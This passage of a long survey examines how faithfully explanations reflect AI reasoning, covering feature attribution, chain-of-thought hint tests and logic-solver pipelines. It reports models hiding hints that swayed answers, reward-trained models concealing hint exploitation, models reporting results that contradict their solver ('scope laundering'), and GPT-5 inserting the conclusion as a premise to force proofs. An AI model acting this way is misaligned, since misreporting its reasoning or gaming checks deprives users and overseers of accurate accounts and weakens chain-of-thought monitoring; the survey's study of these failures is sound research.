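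Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two measures and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the explanation's purpose must determine the choice of measure. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, and whether a list of reasons counts as faithful may depend on the measure.

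Even on a single measure, results depend on the details of the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces a deleted feature. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that a method can improve its faithfulness score just by assigning higher attribution scores overall, because the test then leaves more of the text in place.

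Some difficulties would remain even with better measures. When two features carry much the same information, equally good networks may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a formalisation in Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking has to reflect which feature a particular network relies on, so retraining the network from a different random start may change the ranking.

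### Features that provably fix the output

João Marques-Silva and other researchers in automated reasoning take a different approach. They treat the trained network as a mathematical function and look for a minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee its output. Write v for the actual input, x for any possible input and κ for the classifier. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set X of features sufficient if

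for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

A sufficient set of features is an abductive explanation if no smaller part of it is sufficient. For Ada there are two, {professor} and {fire warden}, whichever network controls the door. Abductive explanations closely resemble minimal justifications, with features in place of stored statements. A related method finds minimal sets of features that, if changed, could change the output. For Ada the only such set is {professor, fire warden}. These sets relate to abductive explanations as minimal repairs relate to justifications.

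#### A relevant feature with a score of zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which this approach and SHAP disagree completely. The model has two inputs, and the task is to explain its output in the last row.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation and x₂ is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂. The average output is 3/4. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and fixing x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The gain and loss cancel, so x₁'s Shapley value is 0. x₂'s Shapley value is positive because of the row with output 3/2, in which x₁ is 0.

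SHAP values correctly account for how the output came to differ from the average. But a reader who sees a zero beside x₁ will conclude that x₁ doesn't matter, even though changing x₁ is the only way to change the output.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature scored higher in absolute value than a relevant one for at least one input. But this happened in at most about a tenth of the roughly one million combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature scored highest of all in fewer than one in 600 combinations.

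Létoffé and colleagues correct the scores by replacing the average output in the Shapley formula with 1 if a set of features is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In their example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Ada's two features get 1/2 each. They reported essentially no correlation between the rankings from SHAP and those from a tool based on this idea, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a small data set about irises and 0 for images of handwritten digits.

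### Four hours for one handwritten digit

Abductive explanations take a lot of computation because a program called a verifier has to prove that no possible change to the features outside the explanation would alter the output. For images, researchers usually limit the proof to changes up to a certain size. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), explaining the classification of one digit took about 21 seconds for a network with 20 hidden units. The explanations contained 71 of the image's 784 pixels on average.

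For a network with 230,000 units, the same kind of explanation took about four hours per image and contained 452 pixels, more than half the picture. The verifier had run out of time trying to prove that these pixels didn't matter, and the standard definition includes such pixels in the explanation even though none had been shown to matter. De Palma and colleagues therefore report two groups separately. For 207 pixels, the verifier found a change to the image that altered the answer, and for 249 the search was inconclusive. This took about 74 minutes. The averages come from only three images, but the door's trace should have made the same distinction when the search for Ada's suspension stopped early.

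The order in which the program tries to drop features also affects the result, as it does when a program deletes premises from a knowledge base. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) observe in *FAME* that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Their method avoids the problem by using cruder bounds to drop many features together. The features it keeps are still provably sufficient, but some may be unnecessary. The method produced the first explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a widely used type of image network, though even that network is far smaller than a modern language model.

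### Features and axioms

An abductive explanation is as valid as a minimal justification, but neither shows what the system used to reach its conclusion. Networks A and B have the same two abductive explanations, so a proof that Ada's professorship guarantees her entry doesn't show that the network relied on her professorship. The same is true of a justification found by a black-box method.

The parallel breaks down because the network's explanation leaves out premises. A justification contains every premise needed to derive the conclusion, so a patient reader can work through it without the reasoner. The set {professor} implies nothing about a door without the network and all its weights as a further premise. For an image, the explanation is a list of pixels, and the proof that they determine the answer depends on millions of weights that aren't in the list.

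If the statements in a justification are true, the statement they entail is also true, whereas an abductive explanation shows only that the network will give a certain answer. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the explanation proves that the network will keep making that mistake as long as the pixels in the explanation stay the same.

The remedy also differs. Engineers can make a reasoner record the premises it uses, and the record will consist of statements that somebody wrote and others can read. They can also make a network record every multiplication. For network A, that record would show that the 1 came from Ada's professorship. For the larger digit classifier, which has 17 million weights, the record would be just as complete, but nobody has a reliable way to turn it into reasons.

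## Chain-of-thought explanations in language models

A language model can write out reasons in a chain of thought before its answer. Nobody can read such reasons off a record of a network's multiplications. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls reading this text one of the most valuable ways to monitor advanced AI, but adds that this method is under threat.

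A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The network takes in all the text so far, calculates a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. By the time it writes the answer, the text includes both the question and the chain of thought, and either can affect the result. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw this as two routes:

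- question → chain of thought → answer
- question → answer

The door's engine can't conclude "Ada is let in" until it has derived "Ada may enter the lab" and checked for a suspension. A language model, however, can reach an answer without using the steps it writes out. Suppose we give a model the seven statements about the door and add a note that the dean expects Ada to be let in. The model could write out the five lines of the professor proof and then answer "yes" because of the note. Each line would be as correct as the engine's, but the text would leave out the actual cause of the answer.

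Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. No single test detects them all.

| Failure | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The network settles on an answer from the question, and the text then argues for it | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it |
| Scaffolding | The network needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation | Alter or remove steps and see whether the answer changes |
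| Hidden code | The choice or order of words carries information that readers can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse |

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023), the experimenters added something to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as a line suggesting option A. If the answer changed and the model's explanation never mentioned the suggestion, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

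Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran a larger version on 12 models whose weights are public:

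1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer. There were 498 questions, from general exams and graduate-level science.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

The experiment took 41,832 runs and left 10,276 cases to judge.

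| Hint | Cases | Text acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| You chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give the answer as B | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody gained unauthorised access to the answer key, which says B | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% Chen reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the provider may have updated the model, so the higher score is not evidence that the model improved.

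Step 3 makes this a better experiment than withdrawing a premise from Ada's case, where she had other grounds for her conclusion. The model gave a different answer without the hint, which is good evidence that the hint made the difference. The test then measures whether the explanation is complete with respect to that one factor.

However, step 3 also excludes every hint that agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway, and a model may rely on those just as much. According to Young's summary of a study by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1's text on 445 logic puzzles acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A high score on misleading hints may therefore be a poor guide to how much the text omits in ordinary use.

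Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the planted feature, in which case we shouldn't expect its explanation to mention it. That is a fair defence against a charge of concealment, but the explanation is still incomplete because it omits something that changed the answer.

#### What the user sees

Many users read only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had given the answer suggested by a hint, and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

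| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The hint appeared in 93% of the chains of thought from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, but in none of its 819 answers. A user who sees only such an answer is worse off than a reader of a paraphrased proof, which is at least meant to convey the reasons.

These figures come from a word search, so they are only a rough guide. A chain that dismisses the professor's opinion still counts as mentioning the hint, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", could easily appear for other reasons. A chain that refers to the hint in different words is counted as not mentioning it.

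### One set of texts, three rates

Measured faithfulness can depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Searching for 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge only the texts that matched no pattern raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 alone judged every case, the rate was 69.7%.

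Most of the disagreement concerned social pressure. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the patterns and panel together scored 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. Sonnet rejected 883 cases that the other method accepted, and accepted only two that it rejected. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these cases, which sounds tolerable until one allows for chance. Cohen's kappa does so with the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

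where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two methods were unrelated. Here pₑ is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537, so κ is about 0.06, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The word patterns cause most of this gap, since on their own they accepted 96.8% of the professor cases. They detect whether the text mentions the professor. Sonnet checked whether the text treats the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know. A chain might mention the opinion but give a false account of its role, for example by working through the problem "independently" and arriving at the professor's wrong answer.

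The choice of judge also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. The same switch moved OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct, and the study had no hand-labelled cases to check them against. A claim that a model is "70% faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and which judge were used.

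### Cutting, corrupting and resampling

Hint tests change the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues changed the chain of thought instead, using four kinds of edit:

- cut the text short and ask for the answer;
- insert a mistake and let the model continue from there;
- reword the beginning and let the model continue;
- replace the text with a row of dots.

Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the second with the product 1 × 2 × 3. The experimenter changes the chain of thought to say the product is 8, and the model still answers 6. Under the test, this means the model ignored its chain of thought, so the chain was unfaithful.

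This conclusion follows only if the model needed the text. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that writing it improved Lanham's results only marginally, so the model could usually answer from the question alone. As with Ada's spare grounds, the test can't distinguish reasoning the model didn't use from reasoning it used but didn't need. A model might also notice the planted mistake and correct it, which would be a sign that it read the text carefully.

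#### Rerunning the model from every step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid unnatural edits. They stop the model after each step of its own text, have it continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. If V(s) is the chance of that answer after the text s, and Q(s, a) is the chance once the model has added step a, the step's "advantage" is

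A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it moved the chance by more than ten percentage points.

In a chain of thought for one geometry problem, one step suggests that there may be an error in the problem's set-up, and a similar-looking step suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first changed nothing, but the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text picked out steps like the second better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best achievable score.

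The team collected 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen3 models. Consequential steps were fairly rare. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one, while responses to easier problems often contained none.

A step can have a low score even if the model used it. Advantage compares a step with what the model would have written otherwise, so a step that the model nearly always writes scores close to zero, however much the answer depends on it. The door's backward engine is an extreme case. It always takes the same next step, so every line of Ada's trace would have an advantage of exactly zero, even though the engine used them all.

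The same problem affects one of the paper's broader conclusions. Turning on Qwen3-1.7B's longer "thinking" mode raised the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues infer that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations includes a new chain of thought, so the result shows that the model reliably reaches the answer when it reasons in text, not whether it could do so without that reasoning.

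### Three requirements and a metric that pointed the wrong way

Jia and colleagues try to measure the two routes without designing a new hint for every task. If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, they require three things:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, so somebody who has read the chain has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, so reading the prompt as well would hardly help to predict the answer.
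- Necessity: the answer changes when the chain does.

Necessity corresponds roughly to the test of use. Sufficiency is weaker than validity, because a bad argument can make its conclusion easy to predict.

A chain can meet all three requirements and still mislead. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to invent an argument for B, and the model then answers B because of that argument. The chain determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on it, and a different chain would have produced a different answer. But the chain never mentions the hint that led the model to write it.

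The new measurements were checked on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that the chain of thought openly followed the hint in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Qwen also scored higher on several of the new measurements. One measure of necessity, which compares the answer's probabilities with and without access to the chain, wrongly reversed this ranking because removing the chain affected Qwen less.

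Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure is unreliable by itself. This may be partly because the model has another basis for its answer. The hint remains in the prompt after the chain of thought is removed, so a model that follows hints can give the same answer even if its chain openly described following the hint.

### Comparing the text with the network's internal states

Activation probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal state, give a more direct view. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Boppana and colleagues used probes to show that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing what looks like reasoning.

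Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compare internal states throughout the chain:

1. Take pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful.
2. At many points in each, translate the state of every layer into the words that it makes the model more likely to write.
3. Find the words that distinguish the faithful chains from the unfaithful ones at each layer and stage.
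4. Train a simple classifier to recognise these patterns in new chains.

In the unfaithful chains, words about the question's content gave way early to words for explaining and reporting. Content words kept appearing in the faithful chains, and words for checking became more common towards the end.

For Qwen3, the classifier averaged 74.9% across five sets of questions, where guessing scores 50%. A language model that judged only the text averaged 57.5%, and the best rival method averaged 65.5%. The internal states contain evidence that the text lacks. But an auditor using the classifier would get about a quarter of cases wrong. The classifier was also trained on existing labels of which chains were faithful, so it inherits any mistakes in how those labels were assigned.

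### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests based on editing the input measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. This is because the tests only compare one output with another. A model could produce its answer in one way and a matching explanation in another, perhaps using different parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and found that the results differed between tests.

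Parcalabescu and Frank are right that a model can pass these tests without its explanations being faithful. Networks A and B opened the door for the same visitors by different calculations, and no test of outputs could distinguish them. But a failed hint test is stronger evidence than Parcalabescu and Frank's argument suggests. If adding a hint changes the answer and the explanation attributes the answer to something else, we know without looking inside the network that the explanation left out a cause. They themselves call self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

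Their own measure, CC-SHAP, calculates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. It uses Shapley values, so it can't distinguish networks A and B either. They describe it only as a small step towards measuring faithfulness.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-consistency as a training goal and faithful self-description as a special case of it. A model trained this way might well describe its behaviour more accurately. But once developers train for consistency, passing a consistency test becomes weaker evidence of anything beyond consistency.

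### What the text is still good for

An incomplete explanation can be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of people from real data sets and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

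(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 77%, for instance, they deliver 7 of the 30 available points, or 23%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. They also helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack. Most of the experiments used explanations written for users, but Mayne and colleagues report the same conclusion for chains of thought.

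Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the four men.

This tests dependence, so it can penalise an accurate record. Ada's trace would count as misleading because it suggests that the door will stay shut after she retires.

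#### When the model needs the text

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence for this, and their own finding that hard problems have more consequential steps is consistent with it. If the model has to write down each intermediate result before it can use it, it can't use the result when that text is removed.

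The range of such tasks is shrinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any chain of thought, succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, which is somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour of a person's time, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chains of thought reveal less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had another model read the chains and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. Most of the decline came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the decline mostly disappeared when the chains were longer.

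The exceptions were two sets of tests in which the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but even the longer chains gave "an independent-looking rationale". In one set, which concerned patients' opinions about their health, Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often than its predecessor's did, so somebody who read only the chain would have missed a disclosure in the answer. Young most often found the reverse pattern.

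Even so, OpenAI found that a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. A monitor can detect a plan to cheat on a test without a complete account of the decision, but an auditor who has to explain a particular decision needs a fuller account, and the published evidence is thin. Davies and Bearman found that by mid-October 2026 none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported a set of tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

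### If a language model wrote Ada's trace

Suppose a language model controls the door and writes the same five lines as the backward engine. The lines would be just as good an argument, but very different evidence of how the system reached its conclusion.

| Line | What the engine must have done | What the language model may have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ada is a professor | Found a1 in the knowledge base | Copied a1 from the prompt, or guessed |
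| 2. Ada is staff | Applied r1 to line 1 | Applied r1, or written a sentence that often follows line 1 |
| 3. Ada may enter the lab | Applied r2 to line 2 | Applied r2, or argued for an answer it had already settled on |
| 4. Ada is not known to be suspended | Looked for a suspension and found none before the search ended | Checked the prompt for an overdue test, or written the line without checking |
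| 5. Ada is let in | Applied r4 to lines 3 and 4 | Relied on those lines, on her being a fire warden, or on the dean's note |

The middle column describes an engine that records its steps as it takes them. If the engine is sound, its design ensures that each line follows and that the engine relied on it, though defaults and time limits can create gaps in line 4. For the language model, someone has to check that each line follows, and only an experiment can show whether the model relied on it. Each line may need a different experiment. Deleting a1 from the prompt would test line 1, but it wouldn't show whether the model had looked for an overdue safety test.

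Both explanations can fail on dependence because Ada has a second ground for entry whichever system controls the door. Both can also be incomplete. The engine's trace omits the order of the rules and any time limit, but an engineer can look these up in the program. The language model's text may omit the dean's note, but an experimenter can test whether the note affected the answer by removing it. The text may also omit influences from the model's training that nobody has thought to test for.

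A chain of thought has one advantage over a proof trace in that it often includes false starts and second thoughts, which the trace leaves out. In this it resembles a search log, although an attempt that appears in the text may not have contributed to the result.

A sentence generated from a proof can misstate the formal line behind it, but a reader can check the sentence against that line. A chain of thought has no formal original, so it can't be mistranslated in this way. But the reader also has nothing to check it against if the model uses a word in an unusual way or the word order carries a hidden message.

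Training may make chains of thought more faithful. Jia and colleagues changed how small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, learn from their successes. One method prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while the model's weights are being updated, which encourages the model to rely on the written reasoning. In tests on arithmetic with hints and on code repair that a model could fake, such methods made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought. But the trained model can still draw directly on the question when it runs. Preventing this completely requires giving the last step to a program, such as a logic engine, that receives only the written premises.

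## Language models that hand their reasoning to a logic engine

A logic engine that receives only written premises can't answer because of a dean's note that isn't among them. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes the usual way to build such a system:

1. A language model translates the question into a formal language.
2. A solver, such as an inference engine, derives an answer from the translation.
3. A language model or a set of templates turns the answer back into ordinary language.

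The derivation accurately records what the solver did even if the language model translated the problem incorrectly. The translation determines whether the solver worked on the question that was asked. *Logic-LM* therefore attaches its condition to the wrong claim when it guarantees that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

### Only staff may enter the archive

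Suppose a user gives such a system two sentences, "Only staff may enter the archive" and "Ben is staff", and asks whether Ben may enter. The sentences don't settle the question, because being staff is required for entry but may not be enough. The table shows how the system handles the question with a correct translation and with the rule reversed.

| Stage | Correct translation | Reversed translation |
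|---|---|---|
| Rule | ∀x (MayEnter(x) → Staff(x)) | ∀x (Staff(x) → MayEnter(x)) |
| Fact | Staff(ben) | Staff(ben) |
| Solver | Proves neither MayEnter(ben) nor its negation | Proves MayEnter(ben) in one step |
| Answer | The rules don't settle whether Ben may enter | Ben may enter, because he is staff and staff may enter |

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists this reversal among eight kinds of mistranslation. The resulting proof passes the tests of validity and use, and a proof checker would accept it. Its only error is that the first premise differs from what the user wrote.

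A user who compares the answer with the original sentence can notice that "only" has disappeared. They might lose that chance if a language model that can see the original question writes the final text. The model could easily write "Ben may enter, because only staff may enter and he is staff", which sounds like an argument from the user's own words.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method it calls "faithful-by-construction". A language model writes its reasoning as a program in a symbolic language, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer. The claim of faithfulness is true of the step from program to answer, because running the program produced the answer, but it doesn't extend to the model's reasons for writing that program.

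Creswell and Shanahan get a similar separation without a solver. Their first language model selects premises by printing labels such as "sentence 3", which ordinary code replaces with the sentences themselves, so the model has almost no way to invent a premise. A second model sees only the selected sentences, not the question, and writes what follows from them. A third matches the final inference to one of the possible answers. Each step therefore starts from given or previously inferred statements, but the inferences can still be wrong. Because the first model sees the question, it could also select premises that favour a particular answer.

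To test whether the answers depended on the reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from true-or-false logic problems and left only the rules. Their system's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it replied that it couldn't answer. A model that wrote a proof and an answer in one go scored 65.4% with the facts and 61.2% without them, so it had hardly used them.

#### A giraffe, a spider and 350 beliefs

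*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called REFLEX. In one example, a language model labels as true both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with higher confidence in the claim about spiders. REFLEX prompts the model for premises that would support each answer, then prompts it to rate whether those premises are true and whether they imply the answer. It repeats this for the premises themselves and for the negation of every statement, producing a network of more than 350 statements on average.

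A solver then labels each statement true or false so as to minimise

(confidence in the beliefs it overturns) + (confidence in the rules it breaks)

In the example, it overturns the belief about spiders and answers "giraffe". Across three sets of questions, the system's beliefs obeyed about 96% of the applicable rules, up from about 87%, while accuracy hardly changed.

Kassner and colleagues claim that REFLEX's final network accurately represents the reasoning behind "the overall system's" prediction. They rightly don't extend this claim to the language model's internal reasoning. The network is still incomplete, though, because REFLEX discards the rules that conflict with the solver's final labels, so the reader doesn't see which rules the solver overrode.

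REFLEX also starts from possible answers and searches for premises that support them. Doing this for only one favoured answer would make it easy to rationalise that answer, so REFLEX does it for every answer and separately checks whether the model rates those premises as true.

#### Seven people at a round table

Moxia, the mathematics program whose prose component can't invent steps, uses its language model for very little. One problem asks how many ways seven people can sit round a table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The model writes down the type of problem and the numbers 7 and 3. Ordinary code seats the other four people in 3! = 6 ways, places the three in the four gaps between them in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, and multiplies to get 144. The explanation lists those steps.

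If the model had overlooked Thomas and written 2 instead of 3, the code's report of how it arrived at 480 would have been just as faithful. Bruno accepts this and writes that the system solves a wrongly transcribed problem "faithfully and wrongly". Moxia also produces Lean theorems for about two thirds of its correct answers on a test of 5,000 problems, and each theorem takes the model's transcription as given. When Bruno first compiled the theorems, two were false, although the corresponding answers were correct. He repaired both before releasing the results.

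### How often the translation goes wrong

A translation can fail to run, or it can run but mean the wrong thing. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) recommends measuring these two errors separately. An auditor should worry more about translations with the wrong meaning, because a program that doesn't run can't produce a misleading proof. Retrying mostly helps with translations that don't run. When *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) let models work as agents, more of their translations compiled, but no more of them were correct.

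Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. On the 203 problems from the FOLIO collection, 98% of GPT-5's attempts compiled and 85% of those gave the right answer, so about 84% of all attempts succeeded. When GPT-5 had to finish the translation before starting the proof, the overall success rate fell to about 57%.

These error rates for answers are a poor guide to errors in translation. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* that wrong formulas can give right answers. If another rule had also let Ben into the archive, reversing the first rule would not have changed the answer. Answers can also be wrong when the translation is faithful. Kim and colleagues examined 124 wrong answers from attempts that combined translation and proof, and a language model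 acting as judge found the translation faithful in 95 of them.

Moxia's results depend heavily on the kind of problem. It gave no wrong answers on the 5,000 test problems, but Bruno had designed its routines around problems of the same types, including the test problems. Of the answers it gave, 84.5% were correct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 68.4% were correct on a harder version.

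#### Contracts and a solver that nobody ran

Real documents are harder than puzzles. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five models clauses from confidentiality agreements and asked whether each clause implied a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The table compares three methods. In the second, the model translated the text into logic and classified the clause itself, although the prompt told it to run the solver. In the third, the researchers ran the solver.

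| Model | Answers directly | Translates, then reports a result | Translates, and the solver decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Only Claude did better with the solver than by answering directly. With the solver, two of the models scored below the 48% they would have got by always choosing the most common label. The solver also made Claude much more cautious. When it answered directly, Claude wrongly said that a statement followed from the clause when the clause left it open in 20.3% of all examples, compared with 3.9% with the solver.

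The middle column is the most worrying because it shows that all five models sometimes reported classifications that contradicted what the solver derived from their own formulas. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A lawyer who saw the formulas and the classification together would naturally assume that the formulas had produced the classification. The contradiction is easy to detect, since anyone with the formulas can run the solver and compare its result with the reported classification.

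### Answers that come before the premises

Even when the solver does run, the language model may already have worked out the answer and written a program that returns it. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, planning problems and logic puzzles. Although the prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, they did some of it in their chain of thought in 85% of cases and reached a complete answer there in 77%.

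The explanation's faithfulness depends on whether the program then relied on that answer. For each program that ran, another language model compared the program with the chain of thought that preceded it.

| What the program did with the earlier answer | Programs | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed some of its decisions in advance | 88 | 1 of 13 |
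| Searched in an order chosen to find it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

So models very often find the answer first, but only about 9% of programs drew on it. For most of the others, the program's search faithfully explains where the output came from. But 37 of the 84 independent programs gave the same wrong answer as the chain of thought, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either one.

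Checking answers won't expose the programs in the first row, since all 26 that printed a correct answer passed. Forty of the 47 programs came from one model on one kind of problem, so the rate could be very different for other models or kinds of problem.

Kim and colleagues tested whether models would change the premises to make a proof succeed. In one condition, they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead of changing the premises to get a proof. Kim and colleagues also found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and proof together.

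The results were worse when the team separated the two stages and told the model not to change its translation. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, the added premise was the conclusion.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but one of its translations is more troubling. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A strict proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain of thought that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then translated it that way, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. Most people would probably read the premise the same way, and the answer was right. But the proof does not show that DeepSeek-R1 made this choice, and the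 model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not detect it.

#### Four ways to catch it

One test is to ask a model to prove both an answer and its negation from the same text. If it succeeds at both, it must have changed its translation of the text, unless the text contradicts itself. On FOLIO, models proved both for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt. Eight problems turned out to have faulty premises or labels, and excluding them left between zero and four.

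**Freezing the translation.** Comparing the premises before and after the proof revealed the ones GPT-5 had added, but this check can't detect a premise that already suited the conclusion when the model first wrote it, as in the Olympic example.

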